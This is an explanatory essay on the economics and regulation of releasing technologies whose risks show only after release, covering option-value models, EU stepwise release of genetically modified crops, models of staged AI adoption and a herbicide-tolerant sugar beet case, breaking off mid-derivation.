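# Releasing novel technologies when only release reveals their risks

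## When release is both irreversible and the only full test

Some technologies have effects that nobody can observe until after release, when nobody can fully recall the technology. Genetically modified crops are the best-known example. Others are viruses that governments introduce to control pests, and mosquitoes that carry a gene drive. More than half of a carrier's offspring inherit this genetic element, so it can spread even if it does not help the carrier. Economists analyse whether to release such technologies with tools they first built in the 1970s to analyse decisions about developing wild land. In the 1980s, regulators settled on release in steps as a practical answer. Companies that deploy AI models partly to learn their hazards now face a similar decision.

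A regulator might have to decide whether farmers may grow a new maize that survives a powerful weedkiller. Laboratory tests can establish whether the plant is poisonous, and greenhouse tests can show how it grows. Neither can show whether birds that live on weed seeds will go hungry, because that depends on how thousands of farmers spray whole fields over several seasons. The effect can be seen only on working farms. If the birds do go hungry, the regulator can withdraw permission, but by then seed may lie in the soil, pollen may have reached other plants, and the birds may not come back.

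Here, release means letting a technology out of containment, whether into a guarded trial plot or into general use. An irreversible cost is harm that continues after the technology is withdrawn. A regulator who has not yet approved the maize holds what economists call a real option: the right, but not the duty, to take a costly, irreversible step now or later. Approval uses up that option. *Quasi-option value*, a guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that the value of the lost option is a real cost of going ahead, and that a plain comparison of expected benefits with expected harms leaves it out.

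### Waiting for information, and releasing to get it

The case for waiting goes back to two 1974 papers, one by the economist Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Both concern irreversible decisions whose future benefits are uncertain. If better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, because whoever waits can still decide either way once the information arrives. That value disappears if there is no prospect of learning more.

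*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a two-period version simple enough to apply to the maize. Using invented numbers, suppose the crop brings a sure benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, it brings either a benefit of 40, with probability 0.8, or a loss of 60, with probability 0.2, and the loss is unavoidable once farmers have the crop. Approving now is worth 10 + (0.8 × 40) − (0.2 × 60) = 30, so a regulator who looks only at averages approves. Now suppose that research will reveal which outcome to expect before the second period begins. A regulator who waits gives up the 10 and approves only if the research predicts a benefit, for an expected value of 0.8 × 40 = 32, slightly more than approving now.

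In this model, waiting is right whenever the expected loss it avoids (here 0.2 × 60 = 12) is larger than the early benefit it forgoes (here 10). The 12 is the quasi-option value, the amount by which someone who ignores the coming information undervalues keeping the crop contained. If the early benefit were 15, immediate approval would be worth 35 and would beat waiting. Arrow and Fisher's view allows for such cases, since irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action and the decision-maker then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs in the usual way.

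Their result covered all-or-nothing choices, and benefits that rise in proportion to scale. Several later economists thought that the effect often fails when the choice is finer, as when a regulator can approve ten hectares or ten thousand. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher re-examined the counterexamples and concluded that the effect holds much more widely, with two true exceptions that they consider rather special. But in their model, too, the information comes from outside, regardless of what the decision-maker does in the meantime.

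That assumption is the weak point for the maize. Fisher and Hanemann use "independent learning" to mean information that does not depend on the development going ahead. It includes learning by waiting, which comes with time, and laboratory learning, which comes from tests in containment, even though somebody has to pay for the tests. "Dependent learning" is information that the development itself produces. For a new technology this is learning by release, which happens only if the technology gets out, and happens faster the more widely it gets out.

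If the regulator can learn about the maize only by releasing it, waiting until the second period provides no new information. Waiting is then worth (0.8 × 40) − (0.2 × 60) = 20, against 30 for approval now, because delay loses the early benefit. Fisher and Hanemann thought it was clear without algebra that the case for some development is stronger when learning depends on development.

The value of releasing only some of the crop first depends on how much that release reveals. Suppose that planting one per cent of the land would reveal everything. The regulator plants it, collects a hundredth of the early benefit, and extends the crop to the rest only if the results are good. If they are bad, only that one per cent goes on causing losses. The plan is worth 31.98, almost as much as waiting for free information and more than approving the whole area at once. If one per cent reveals almost nothing,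 because the birds respond only when whole districts change, the advantage shrinks or vanishes. Fisher and Hanemann call the relation between how much one develops and how much one learns the information production function. Later economists built formal models of how much to release first.

They also doubted that dependent learning is common where the environment is at stake. Their example of it is oil off the California coast, where a company drills exploratory wells to learn the economic benefit of exploiting a field. They argued that uncertainty about environmental losses can usually be reduced by separate research that needs no development, such as a study of the medicinal properties of wild plants. They are probably right about much of what regulators want to know about a crop. The maize is a harder case because part of the environmental harm depends on how farmers behave, which is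 hard to study separately from the release.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

The word "irreversible" is vaguer than it looks. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs one way, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. The OECD observes that irreversibility has many degrees. For example, farmland that replaced a primary forest may one day become a secondary forest that looks just like the old one but has a different ecology.

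When people call a release irreversible, they may mean that nobody can recall the organism. Seeds persist in soil, pollen travels, and insects disperse. The extreme case is a self-spreading organism, which can grow from a small release to a whole population without further releases.

"Irreversible" may instead mean that nobody can repair the damage. Damage can be permanent even when the organism is easy to recall. Farmers could plough in every plant of a sterile crop, but a rare flower that had lost its last site to the spraying regime that came with it would still be gone. Conversely, a gene might persist in a wild grass indefinitely without any effect that anyone minds.

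In the remaining sense, release is irreversible because people come to depend on the technology. Farmers buy machinery to suit the new crop, seed merchants drop the old varieties, and firms and their employees come to rely on the sales. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. A ban remains legally possible, but it becomes expensive, and the people who would bear the expense can oppose it at the ballot box and in court.

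Each kind of irreversibility calls for different precautions. Sterile plants and wide isolation distances make recall easier, habitat restoration may repair some damage, and time-limited permits and a supply of the old seed help people return to the old crop. A safeguard against one kind can be useless against another, so a regulator learns little from a developer's assurance that a product is "reversible" unless the developer specifies in which respect.

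Delay can have irreversible effects too. The OECD gives climate policy as an example. Waiting for better science avoids irrecoverable spending on controls that may prove unnecessary, but the warming that accumulates in the meantime may be permanent. If the maize would have replaced a more damaging way of killing weeds, a regulator who waits faces the same trade-off.

### Release step by step

Regulators had to act before economists had finished their work. In 1986, the OECD published a report on the safety of recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists have spliced together). That year, its council recommended that member countries develop modified organisms for farming "in a stepwise fashion", from the laboratory to the growth chamber and greenhouse, then to limited field testing, and finally to large-scale field testing.

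Four years later the Council of the European Communities, in *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), brought the idea into European law. Its preamble describes staged release, which it calls the "step by step" principle. Developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, but only if an evaluation of the earlier steps, in terms of human health and the environment, indicates that they can take the next one. The preamble adds that no product should reach the market without satisfactory field testing in the ecosystems that its use could affect. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) replaced the 1990 law, during a moratorium on new approvals, and kept both passages almost unchanged.

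Each step tests different things. In the laboratory, researchers check whether the new gene is stable, whether it does what they intended, and whether the substances it produces are toxic. In the greenhouse, they study how the whole plant grows and flowers, and how it affects a few chosen insects, without exposing it to the weather. In small field trials, they can measure how far pollen travels, whether seed survives the winter, and how the plant fares among real pests, on plots small enough to guard and clear. Large field trials are for effects that a small plot cannot show. An animal that ranges over several fields is barely affected by a few rows of maize, and a technician who sprays by protocol does not spray the way a farmer would in a wet spring.

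Once the crop is on sale, farmers grow it across the full range of soils, regions and farming practices, and for long enough that rare or slow effects can appear. The 2001 directive requires a monitoring plan to catch direct, indirect, immediate, delayed and unforeseen effects on health and the environment after marketing. Von Kries and Winter (2011), in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, treat monitoring, within limits, as one more step in the series. Some of it checks particular assumptions from the risk assessment, and the rest is a general watch for unanticipated harms.

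Staged release lets developers learn from releasing a technology a little at a time. It works if each early step is small enough to undo and produces the knowledge needed for the next decision.

Both European directives state that living organisms may reproduce and cross frontiers whether people release them "in large or small amounts", for experiments or for sale, and that the effects may be irreversible. So even a small trial may be irreversible. As a remedy, the 2001 directive's preamble only calls for a search for ways to control or retrieve modified organisms in the event of severe risk. The directive does more about people's difficulty in going back. Its preamble provides that a first consent to market a product should run only for a fixed period, and that authorities should be able to revise all the consent's conditions on renewal.

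Von Kries and Winter, who are lawyers, found that authorities in the European Union can demand data from earlier steps toward release and refuse a permit if the data are inadequate, but cannot order a test at one step solely because the next step will need the result. A developer may therefore run a field trial, look mainly at yield, and truthfully report that it found no harm. Von Kries and Winter argue that authorities should not accept such a blanket statement unless the trial tested for the harm in question. They also read the rules as forbidding an authority to leave a well-founded suspicion to the monitoring stage when an earlier step could have tested it.

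The principle also has less legal force than its fame suggests. Because it is in the preamble, it guides how the binding articles are read but does not bind on its own. Austria made it a condition of every permit, while Germany requires only that risk assessments draw on experience from earlier steps. Outside Europe, von Kries and Winter found specific rules for three stages of field testing in China, a passage in a policy document in the United States, and nothing in Brazil. The Chinese rules were the most exact about the steps, but vaguer than the European ones about how safe a crop must be to pass.

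### Release as a social experiment

Philosophers and sociologists encountered the same problem when studying political control of technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but cannot tell what needs changing. By the time they can tell, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). One of his examples is the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. He wanted decision-makers to accept their ignorance and prefer choices they could reverse and correct, rather than count on better forecasting to solve the problem. Staged release follows that advice and softens the dilemma, which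 is worst when people learn what needs changing only after they have lost control. It is a bet that, for a while, they will know enough to act and still be able to change the technology.

Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, went further and described many releases as experiments on society. They wrote that releasing modified bacteria is the only way to determine conclusively whether they harm the environment. In their account, scientists have long been free to be wrong on the condition that what happens in the laboratory is reversible, can be interrupted, or is too small to matter outside. Release breaks this condition, and the public then carries the risk of scientific error. Their most telling example is a serious fire at the Browns Ferry reactor in the United States in 1975, which started when someone used a candle to look for leaks. The previous year's official safety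 study had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. Tests that took this possibility into account then exposed unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors. Yet Krohn and Weyer do not count every risky innovation as an experiment. An experiment needs hypotheses, arrangements for observing the effects, and an organised research process. A field trial in which nobody looks for ecological harm hardly qualifies, although it exposes the neighbours to the same risk as a trial in which someone does.

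In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel drew on medical ethics to propose sixteen conditions for judging whether releasing a technology as an experiment is acceptable. Several concern learning and control. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and the experimenters should monitor the results, contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions protect the people exposed, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be free to withdraw. Any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated. A regulator could meet most of these conditions with the maize. The freedom to withdraw would be hard to provide, because someone who lives beside the field, unlike a patient in a drug trial, would have to move house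 to leave the experiment. With a self-spreading organism, even moving may not help, and the developer may lose the ability to stop after the first release. Several of the other conditions depend on that ability.

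## Economic models of how much to release first

If a regulator can learn about the new maize only by letting farmers grow it, someone has to decide how much they may grow at first. The trial must be large enough to reveal any harm, but not so large that it causes the damage it was meant to warn of. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans builds a simple model of this trade-off. He wrote it about AI, but the algebra is general and fits a crop equally well.

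### Gans's two-period model

In the first period, the regulator chooses the share x of the land, between 0 and 1, on which farmers may sow the maize, and in the second period it chooses again. Each unit of release brings a benefit b per period. If the maize is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b, so nobody would knowingly release it. The regulator initially thinks the maize is harmful with probability µ. It gives second-period results slightly less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor δ just below 1.

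In the model, releasing the maize is the only way to learn whether it is harmful. If it is, the first release reveals the harm with probability x, the share of land sown. Sowing a tenth of the land therefore gives a one-in-ten chance of discovering the harm, and sowing all of it makes discovery certain. A harmless crop never causes a false alarm, so an alarm proves that the maize is harmful. If the first period passes without an alarm, the probability of harm falls from µ to µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx), a larger drop when more land was sown.

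With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a regulator who expects to learn nothing releases the maize everywhere if the probability of harm, µ, is below 0.25, because the average benefit, b, then exceeds the average damage, µd.

Now suppose that the regulator can learn from a release and that release is fully reversible, so that after an alarm the crop and its effects disappear. Full release is worth b − µd in the first period and, because the crop stays only if it is harmless, δ(1 − µ)b in the second. The sum is at least zero when µ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 0.388 with these numbers. When µ is between 0.25 and 0.388, the regulator accepts an expected loss now to learn whether the crop is harmful. With a probability of harm of 0.30, for instance, full release loses 0.20 on average in the first period and gains 0.63 in the second. A partial release is never better than both extremes, since a wider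 release brings more information and the regulator can fully reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

Irreversible release is the more interesting case. Whatever farmers sow in the first period now stays. After an alarm the regulator can refuse to extend the crop, but the share x goes on causing a net loss of d − b per unit. After a quiet period, the regulator extends the crop to all the land. The expected value of the whole plan is

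(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what the plan would be worth if the regulator learned nothing and extended the crop anyway, and the second is the value of learning. The maize is harmful with probability µ. If it is, the first release reveals the harm with probability x, and the regulator then keeps the maize off the remaining 1 − x of the land, which saves d − b on each unit. The product x(1 − x) is zero at both extremes, because the regulator learns nothing with no release, and a full release reveals any harm but leaves no land to protect.

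The partial release with the highest value is

x = 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2δµ(d − b)).

The regulator starts from half the land and adjusts upwards if the maize looks good on average, or downwards if it looks bad. When µ is at or below b/((1 + δ)d − δb), or 0.149 in the example, the formula gives 1 or more and the regulator releases everything at once. Never releasing the crop is worth zero, and the best partial release is worth more than that only up to a µ of about 0.286.

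| Probability of harm (µ) | First release, no learning | First release, learning and reversible | First release, learning and irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.28 | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When release is irreversible, the prospect of learning leads an optimistic regulator to release less at first and a pessimistic one to release more. If the probability of harm is 0.20, a regulator who expects to learn nothing releases the maize everywhere, for an expected value of 0.38. One who expects to learn holds back 31 per cent of the land at first, which raises the expected value to 0.43. If the probability is 0.28, a regulator who expects to learn nothing refuses release, while one who expects to learn releases the maize on 42 per cent of the land. This adds only about 0.026 to the expected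 value, and it leaves a 16 per cent chance that the maize is harmful, the first release fails to show it, and the regulator then extends it to the whole country.

As the probability of harm rises, the best first release shrinks to about 41 per cent of the land and then drops straight to zero. It is never small because the chance of discovering harm is assumed to equal the share of land released. A trial on one per cent of the land would miss a harmful crop 99 times in 100, so a clean result would be only weak evidence of safety. At a probability of harm of 0.28, the first release has to exceed 14 per cent of the land before a period with no sign of harm would persuade the regulator to continue. In a newspaper-style column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments to identify harms while it is still possible to limit them. That advice is sensible if small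 releases reveal a lot for their size, but it does not follow from this version of his model.

The January 2024 draft of the paper gives different thresholds because of algebra mistakes. For reversible release it has d − δb where the model gives d + δb, which would raise the cut-off in the example from 0.388 to 0.61. The formula for the best partial release has the wrong numerator, and the draft omits the comparison with never releasing, so it allows partial releases up to a probability of 0.329, including some that lose on average. These mistakes do not affect the main argument. Gans (2025), the version published under the same title, keeps the conclusion that learning by release generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if people can reverse the adoption.

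The size of the damage matters as well as its probability. If farmers could cut the damage in the example from 4 to 3 by restoring some of the birds' habitat, a regulator who put the probability of harm at 0.20 would release everything instead of 69 per cent, because an alarm is worth less when the harm it prevents is smaller. Gans concludes more generally that a planner who intends to invest in mitigating harm has less need to learn how to avoid it.

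### What staging depends on

In Gans's irreversible case, the maize persists where farmers have sown it but does not spread. A self-spreading organism might instead reach all the land by the second period, however small the first release. The first release would still reveal any harm with probability x, but the regulator would have no unaffected land left to protect. The second part of the formula would then disappear, and the plan would be worth (x + δ)(b − µd).

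The regulator's best policy is then the same as with no learning, which is to release everything if the probability of harm is below 0.25 and nothing if it is above. Staging the release doesn't help in either case. At a probability of 0.20, starting small only postpones the benefits. At 0.28, full release has an expected loss of 0.228. A trial on a single field has an expected loss of about 0.108, nearly half as much, and nobody can act on the warning it gives. Laboratory learning and learning by waiting are still valuable because they can happen while the organism is in containment.

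Staged release helps only if a small release stays small, reveals the harm, and does so early enough for people to act. Gans's formula assumes all three, and changing these assumptions one at a time gives an idea of how much each matters.

If the maize does not spread but the trials are half as informative, sowing a tenth of the land has a one-in-twenty chance of exposing a harmful crop. At a probability of harm of 0.20, the best first release rises from 69 to 87 per cent of the land, because the trials are less likely to reveal harm in time to protect the land held back. At 0.28, it falls from 42 per cent to zero, because the expected benefit of learning no longer outweighs the expected loss from sowing. Less informative trials therefore bring the best first release closer to all or nothing, which would be the right choice without trials.

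An otherwise well-designed trial can fail because of timing. If the birds decline slowly and the alarm sounds only after the second decision, the regulator again gets no usable information. A regulator who does not realise this is worse off than one who never ran the trial. At a probability of harm of 0.28, such a regulator sows 42 per cent of the land, sees nothing wrong, revises the probability down to 0.18 and extends the crop everywhere. The revision is a mistake, because the harm could not have shown yet. The plan seemed to be worth 0.026 but has an expected loss of 0.16.

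One remedy for slow signals is to stay longer at the same scale. Gans suggests that in a model with more periods, it could be best to start with some release and hold it at that level through several rounds of observation before expanding. But if the release is irreversible, any damage to the land already sown continues in the meantime. This approach also doesn't work for an organism that spreads on its own.

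### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the opposite assumption, that the rate of learning about a technology's risks does not depend on how many sectors of the economy have adopted it. They study a technology that every sector could adopt and that improves faster than the one it replaces. It may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

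A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The sectors with the least to lose therefore switch first, and others follow as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is coming at all, and a sector has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the new one by 2.6 per cent, and the discount rate is 4 per cent.

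With those numbers, every sector adopts the technology in about 40 years. Adoption follows a convex path, starting slowly and then speeding up. By their formula, only about 3 per cent of sectors would have switched after 20 years, 29 per cent after 30 and 78 per cent after 40. Over the same 40 years, the probability that a disaster is still to come falls from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. These figures depend heavily on parameters that, as they acknowledge, nobody knows well.

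In the model, a technology that improves faster may warrant slower adoption. If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason is that the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that faster growth puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay now forfeits a smaller part of them. Both reasons apply only if the damage is large. In a sector where the damage would be less than the output gained from the technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

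Adoption in this model is gradual only because sectors differ in how much they stand to lose. Each sector switches all at once, and early adopters teach the others nothing, so the gradual path does not itself support staged release. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption that early adopters teach nothing by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. They also say that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but they leave that to future work.

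Gans translated their assumption into his own model as "lab learning", a term that covers both learning by waiting and laboratory learning. In this version, the harm from a harmful crop is discovered with a fixed probability, whatever the size of the first release. If that probability is one half and release is irreversible, the regulator should release everything when the probability of harm is below 0.187, and otherwise release nothing until the result is known. A partial release is never best because it would provide no extra information.

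Even a mediocre laboratory test can be a better way to learn about harm than a staged release, because it puts no land at risk. For the same maize, with a 0.20 probability of harm, the best first release is 69 per cent of the land if knowledge comes only from farms, and zero if it comes from a laboratory. Waiting for a free laboratory test that catches half of all harmful crops is worth 0.45, slightly more than the 0.43 from the best staged release. When the probability of harm is 0.28, waiting for the test is worth 0.27, roughly ten times as much as staging.

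These economists thus disagree mostly about how people can learn about harms, and the answer may differ from one harm to another. Gans thinks laboratory study works when the process behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. The effects on the birds' food supply are hard to study in a laboratory for that reason.

### When both kinds of learning are possible

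In most real decisions, some information arrives by itself and some comes from acting. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, extended Arrow and Fisher's problem of developing wild land to include both. In their model, information has a fixed probability of arriving by itself before the second decision, and developing some of the land raises that probability in proportion to the area developed. They call the value of the information that arrives by itself the waiting value. The testing value is the owner's additional gain from also being able to learn by developing.

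Suppose each unit of land has an even chance of later proving worth 1 more wild than developed, and otherwise proves worth 2 less. Keeping all the land wild for the first period loses 0.30 in income. The owner has a one-in-two chance of learning the land's value without developing any of it, and developing all of it would add one chance in three. If waiting were the only way to learn, the owner would develop everything immediately, because the information would not be worth the lost income. When developing land can also provide the information, the best choice is to develop 65 per cent and keep 35 per cent wild until the next decision.

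Here the chance to learn by developing saves some of the land, but it can also lead to more development. If keeping the land wild costs only 0.15, an owner who could learn only by waiting would keep all of it wild, while one who can also test develops a fifth. In both cases, testing replaces an extreme choice with an intermediate one. Whether this means more or less development depends on which extreme the owner would otherwise have chosen, as with the optimistic and pessimistic regulators in Gans's model.

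Attanasi and Montesano also claim that the two kinds of information complement each other, with the testing value always rising with the chance of learning by waiting. Their own formulas support this only where the alternative to testing is to develop everything, as in the example with a cost of 0.30. In that case, the land that testing saves is worth keeping only if information arrives, from either source. Where the alternative is to keep everything wild, the free information that comes from waiting makes testing less useful. With a cost of 0.15, raising the chance of free information from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the testing value from about 0.007 to less than 0.001. A regulator who can expect good laboratory results soon, and who would wait for them anyway, has little reason to run a risky field trial in the meantime.

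### When the developer chooses the scale

The models so far assume that one decision-maker weighs all the benefits and harms. In practice, the company that sells the technology usually proposes the scale of release, and it may bear little of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear only part of the harm adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it across sectors in the wrong order, if the sectors where it would harm society most are those where it would harm the firms least.

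Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that developers may think their product is safer than the rest of society does. In their model, a developer can first release an algorithm to a limited group of users. A test with more users is more likely to produce information, but the first users add the most to that chance. For example, if a test with 100,000 users were certain to yield an answer, a test with 1,000 might have a one-in-ten chance, compared with one in a hundred under Gans's assumption. This makes small tests attractive. When an algorithm looks too risky for full release, the best policy in the model always includes some testing, unless setting up a test has a large fixed cost.

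An unregulated developer would test on more people than society would like, and would later release some algorithms that do more harm than good. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax on actual damage works if developers and society agree about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so the tax doesn't deter it enough. A tax on expected damage would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, but the regulator can't observe their beliefs, and they would all have a reason to claim to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

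They recommend limits on quantity instead. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or to require a test on a limited number of users, an arrangement regulators call a sandbox. After the test, the regulator either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. Every developer is at least as optimistic as society, so each one wants to test at least as widely as the limit allows and therefore tests up to the limit.

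The result depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the product. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so nothing learned in the first period can affect the decision. The regulator should then allow any product whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and forbid the rest. This rule agrees with Gans's model for an organism that spreads on its own. It is too extreme for a crop that persists without spreading, because the regulator can still use what it learns from the first fields to protect the others.

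*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines most of these elements. In the model, a firm chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. Information comes both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and the two may interact, as when a side effect of an early release becomes visible only years later. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator does not know what else the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants.

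They propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may scale up to the cap without penalty but no further, and the regulator revises the cap as new information comes in. In Gans's example, with a 0.20 probability of harm, this limit would be 69 per cent of the land in the first period. In the second period, it would stay at 69 per cent after an alarm and rise to 100 per cent otherwise.

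Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee. Under any other policy, some combination of what the firm might know and want leaves society no better off than the speed limit guarantees. The simpler part of the proof is that the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not, in which case no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. The harder part shows that a better-informed firm never makes society worse off under the speed limit. Such a firm may go more slowly than the limit allows, because it has had bad news or wants to keep its options open. They prove that whenever the firm gains from this restraint, society gains too.

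That proof assumes that the technology is either good or bad, and that the firm and society both want more of it if it is good and less if it is bad. It also assumes that the firm weighs losses less heavily than society does, or gains more heavily. The firm is therefore more willing to take risks, so if it would rather hold back, society would too. The assumption about the firm's weighting seems reasonable for a company that can leave much of the damage to others. It would fail for a firm so afraid of lawsuits or bad publicity that it held back a product society would want, and a cap could not correct this because it can only limit release.

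The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A regulator might announce a strict rule, then find once the technology has spread that another rule would be better for society from then on. A firm that foresaw this could act to bring about the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator can never switch to another policy that would do at least as well whatever the firm knows and wants, and better in some cases. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best worst-case guarantee over both the firm's knowledge and its preferences.

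The theorems establish the form of the rule, but to set the cap a regulator still has to estimate the benefits, the damage, the probability of harm and the speed of learning, as in the simpler models. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide on the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. They also assume that the technology spreads only when the firm scales it up. A regulator can cap the area that a seed company sows, but not the area that a self-spreading organism reaches, so a cap on such an organism can hold only before its first release.

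## Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet and maize in the European Union

In the late 1990s, governments in the European Union (EU) had to decide whether to allow genetically modified plants whose risks only release would reveal, and for several years they approved no new ones. Companies could already sell 18 modified plants in the EU, including varieties of maize, rapeseed, soybeans and chicory, according to a timeline on the Czech news site Enviweb. The last new modified foods before this pause won approval in April 1998, and two carnations, altered for longer vase life and new colours, followed in October.

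In June 1999 France and Greece asked the EU's environment ministers for a formal moratorium. The ministers refused but agreed on tighter rules. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reported that these rules would in effect stop approvals until a new licensing law was ready. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. In their statement (eu.dk, *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, 1999), they also asked for risk assessment suited to European ecosystems and spoke of restoring public and market confidence. By March 2003, 19 applications were waiting, ten of them to grow a crop, according to Times Higher Education (2003).

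The moratorium kept herbicide-tolerant sugar beet off European farms. Young beet plants compete so poorly with weeds that uncontrolled weeds can destroy the whole crop. The seed companies Monsanto and Aventis had developed beets that survive the weedkillers glyphosate and glufosinate, respectively. Each chemical kills a wide range of weeds, so growers could use simpler mixtures and choose more freely when to spray. Both also break down quickly and are less toxic than most of the products they would replace.

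People feared harms that would persist after the crop was gone. Beet pollen could carry the tolerance gene to wild and weedy relatives, whose hybrid offspring might invade fields. Bacteria might take up the gene, and weeds might evolve resistance to the herbicide. Critics also worried about effects on wildlife in the fields, which researchers in the United Kingdom later measured on working farms.

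### How much irreversible harm is tolerable

Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, asked whether the EU had been right to hold the beet back. They took the position of a regulator in 1995, the year before American farmers began to grow modified crops commercially, who can approve the beet at once or put the decision off. The regulator has three sums to consider, each covering all future years and discounted to the present:

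- W is the reversible benefit, net of reversible costs. It consists of cheaper weed control and better yields, and it ends if farmers go back to ordinary beet.
- R is the irreversible benefit, meaning the lasting damage to health, wildlife and climate that farmers avoid by using less pesticide and diesel.
- I is the irreversible cost.

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours release whenever W is greater than I − R. Demont and colleagues require a larger W, to cover the value of the option to wait, which is lost on approval. *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, a book chapter by Demont, Wesseler and Tollens on the same crop, works through the case of a single farmer. To grow the new beet, he needs a planting machine that costs him €1,600 after he sells his old one, and he cannot resell it. The beet will add either €300 or €100 a year to his income, with equal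 odds, and he will know which after one year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, switching now is worth €400 on average, while waiting a year and switching only if the gain is €300 is worth €636. If he could resell the machine at cost, he would have no reason to wait.

For the regulator's problem, Demont and colleagues replace the single piece of news with a benefit that changes all the time. They assume that W follows geometric Brownian motion, a process that financial economists often use for share prices:

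dW = αW dt + σW dz.

Over a short interval dt, W grows by a steady percentage, α, and moves up or down by a random percentage. The volatility, σ, sets the typical size of the random moves, and dz is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. Because all the changes are percentages, W can shrink but never falls below zero. Past changes don't affect the odds of future ones, so a bad year doesn't make a recovery more likely, and the range of plausible values widens the further ahead one looks.

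While the regulator waits, it holds an option whose value, F(W), depends on the current W. Demont and colleagues price it as traders price an option on a share. They imagine a portfolio that combines the option with an opposite position in assets that carry the same risk as W. The risks cancel, so the portfolio must earn the risk-free interest rate, r. That requirement leads to the equation

½σ²W²F″ + (r − δ)WF′ − rF = 0,

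where δ is the return that investors demand for bearing the risk, μ, minus the growth rate, α. The option is worthless if W is zero, which leaves a solution of the form F = AW^β, where A is a constant and β is the root greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

It remains to find W*, the level of W at which the regulator should stop waiting. At that level, the option must be worth exactly what the regulator gets by using it, so AW*^β = W* − (I − R). The two values must also rise at the same rate there, so βAW*^(β−1) = 1, because otherwise the regulator could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. Multiplying this second condition by W*/β gives AW*^β = W*/β. Substituting that into the first gives

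W* = [β/(β − 1)] × (I − R).

The factor β/(β − 1), called the hurdle rate, is always above 1 and rises with both the volatility and the growth of W. At the interest rates Demont and colleagues use, 4.5 per cent for r and 10.5 per cent for μ, a benefit that doesn't grow and has a volatility of 20 per cent a year has a β of 4.5 and a hurdle rate of 1.29. Doubling the volatility raises the hurdle rate to 1.97. Keeping the volatility at 20 per cent but adding growth of 4 per cent a year raises it to 1.55, because a growing benefit is less urgent to collect now.

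A regulator could apply this rule directly if somebody could put a figure on I. Nobody could, so Demont and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the largest irreversible cost at which immediate release is still worthwhile:

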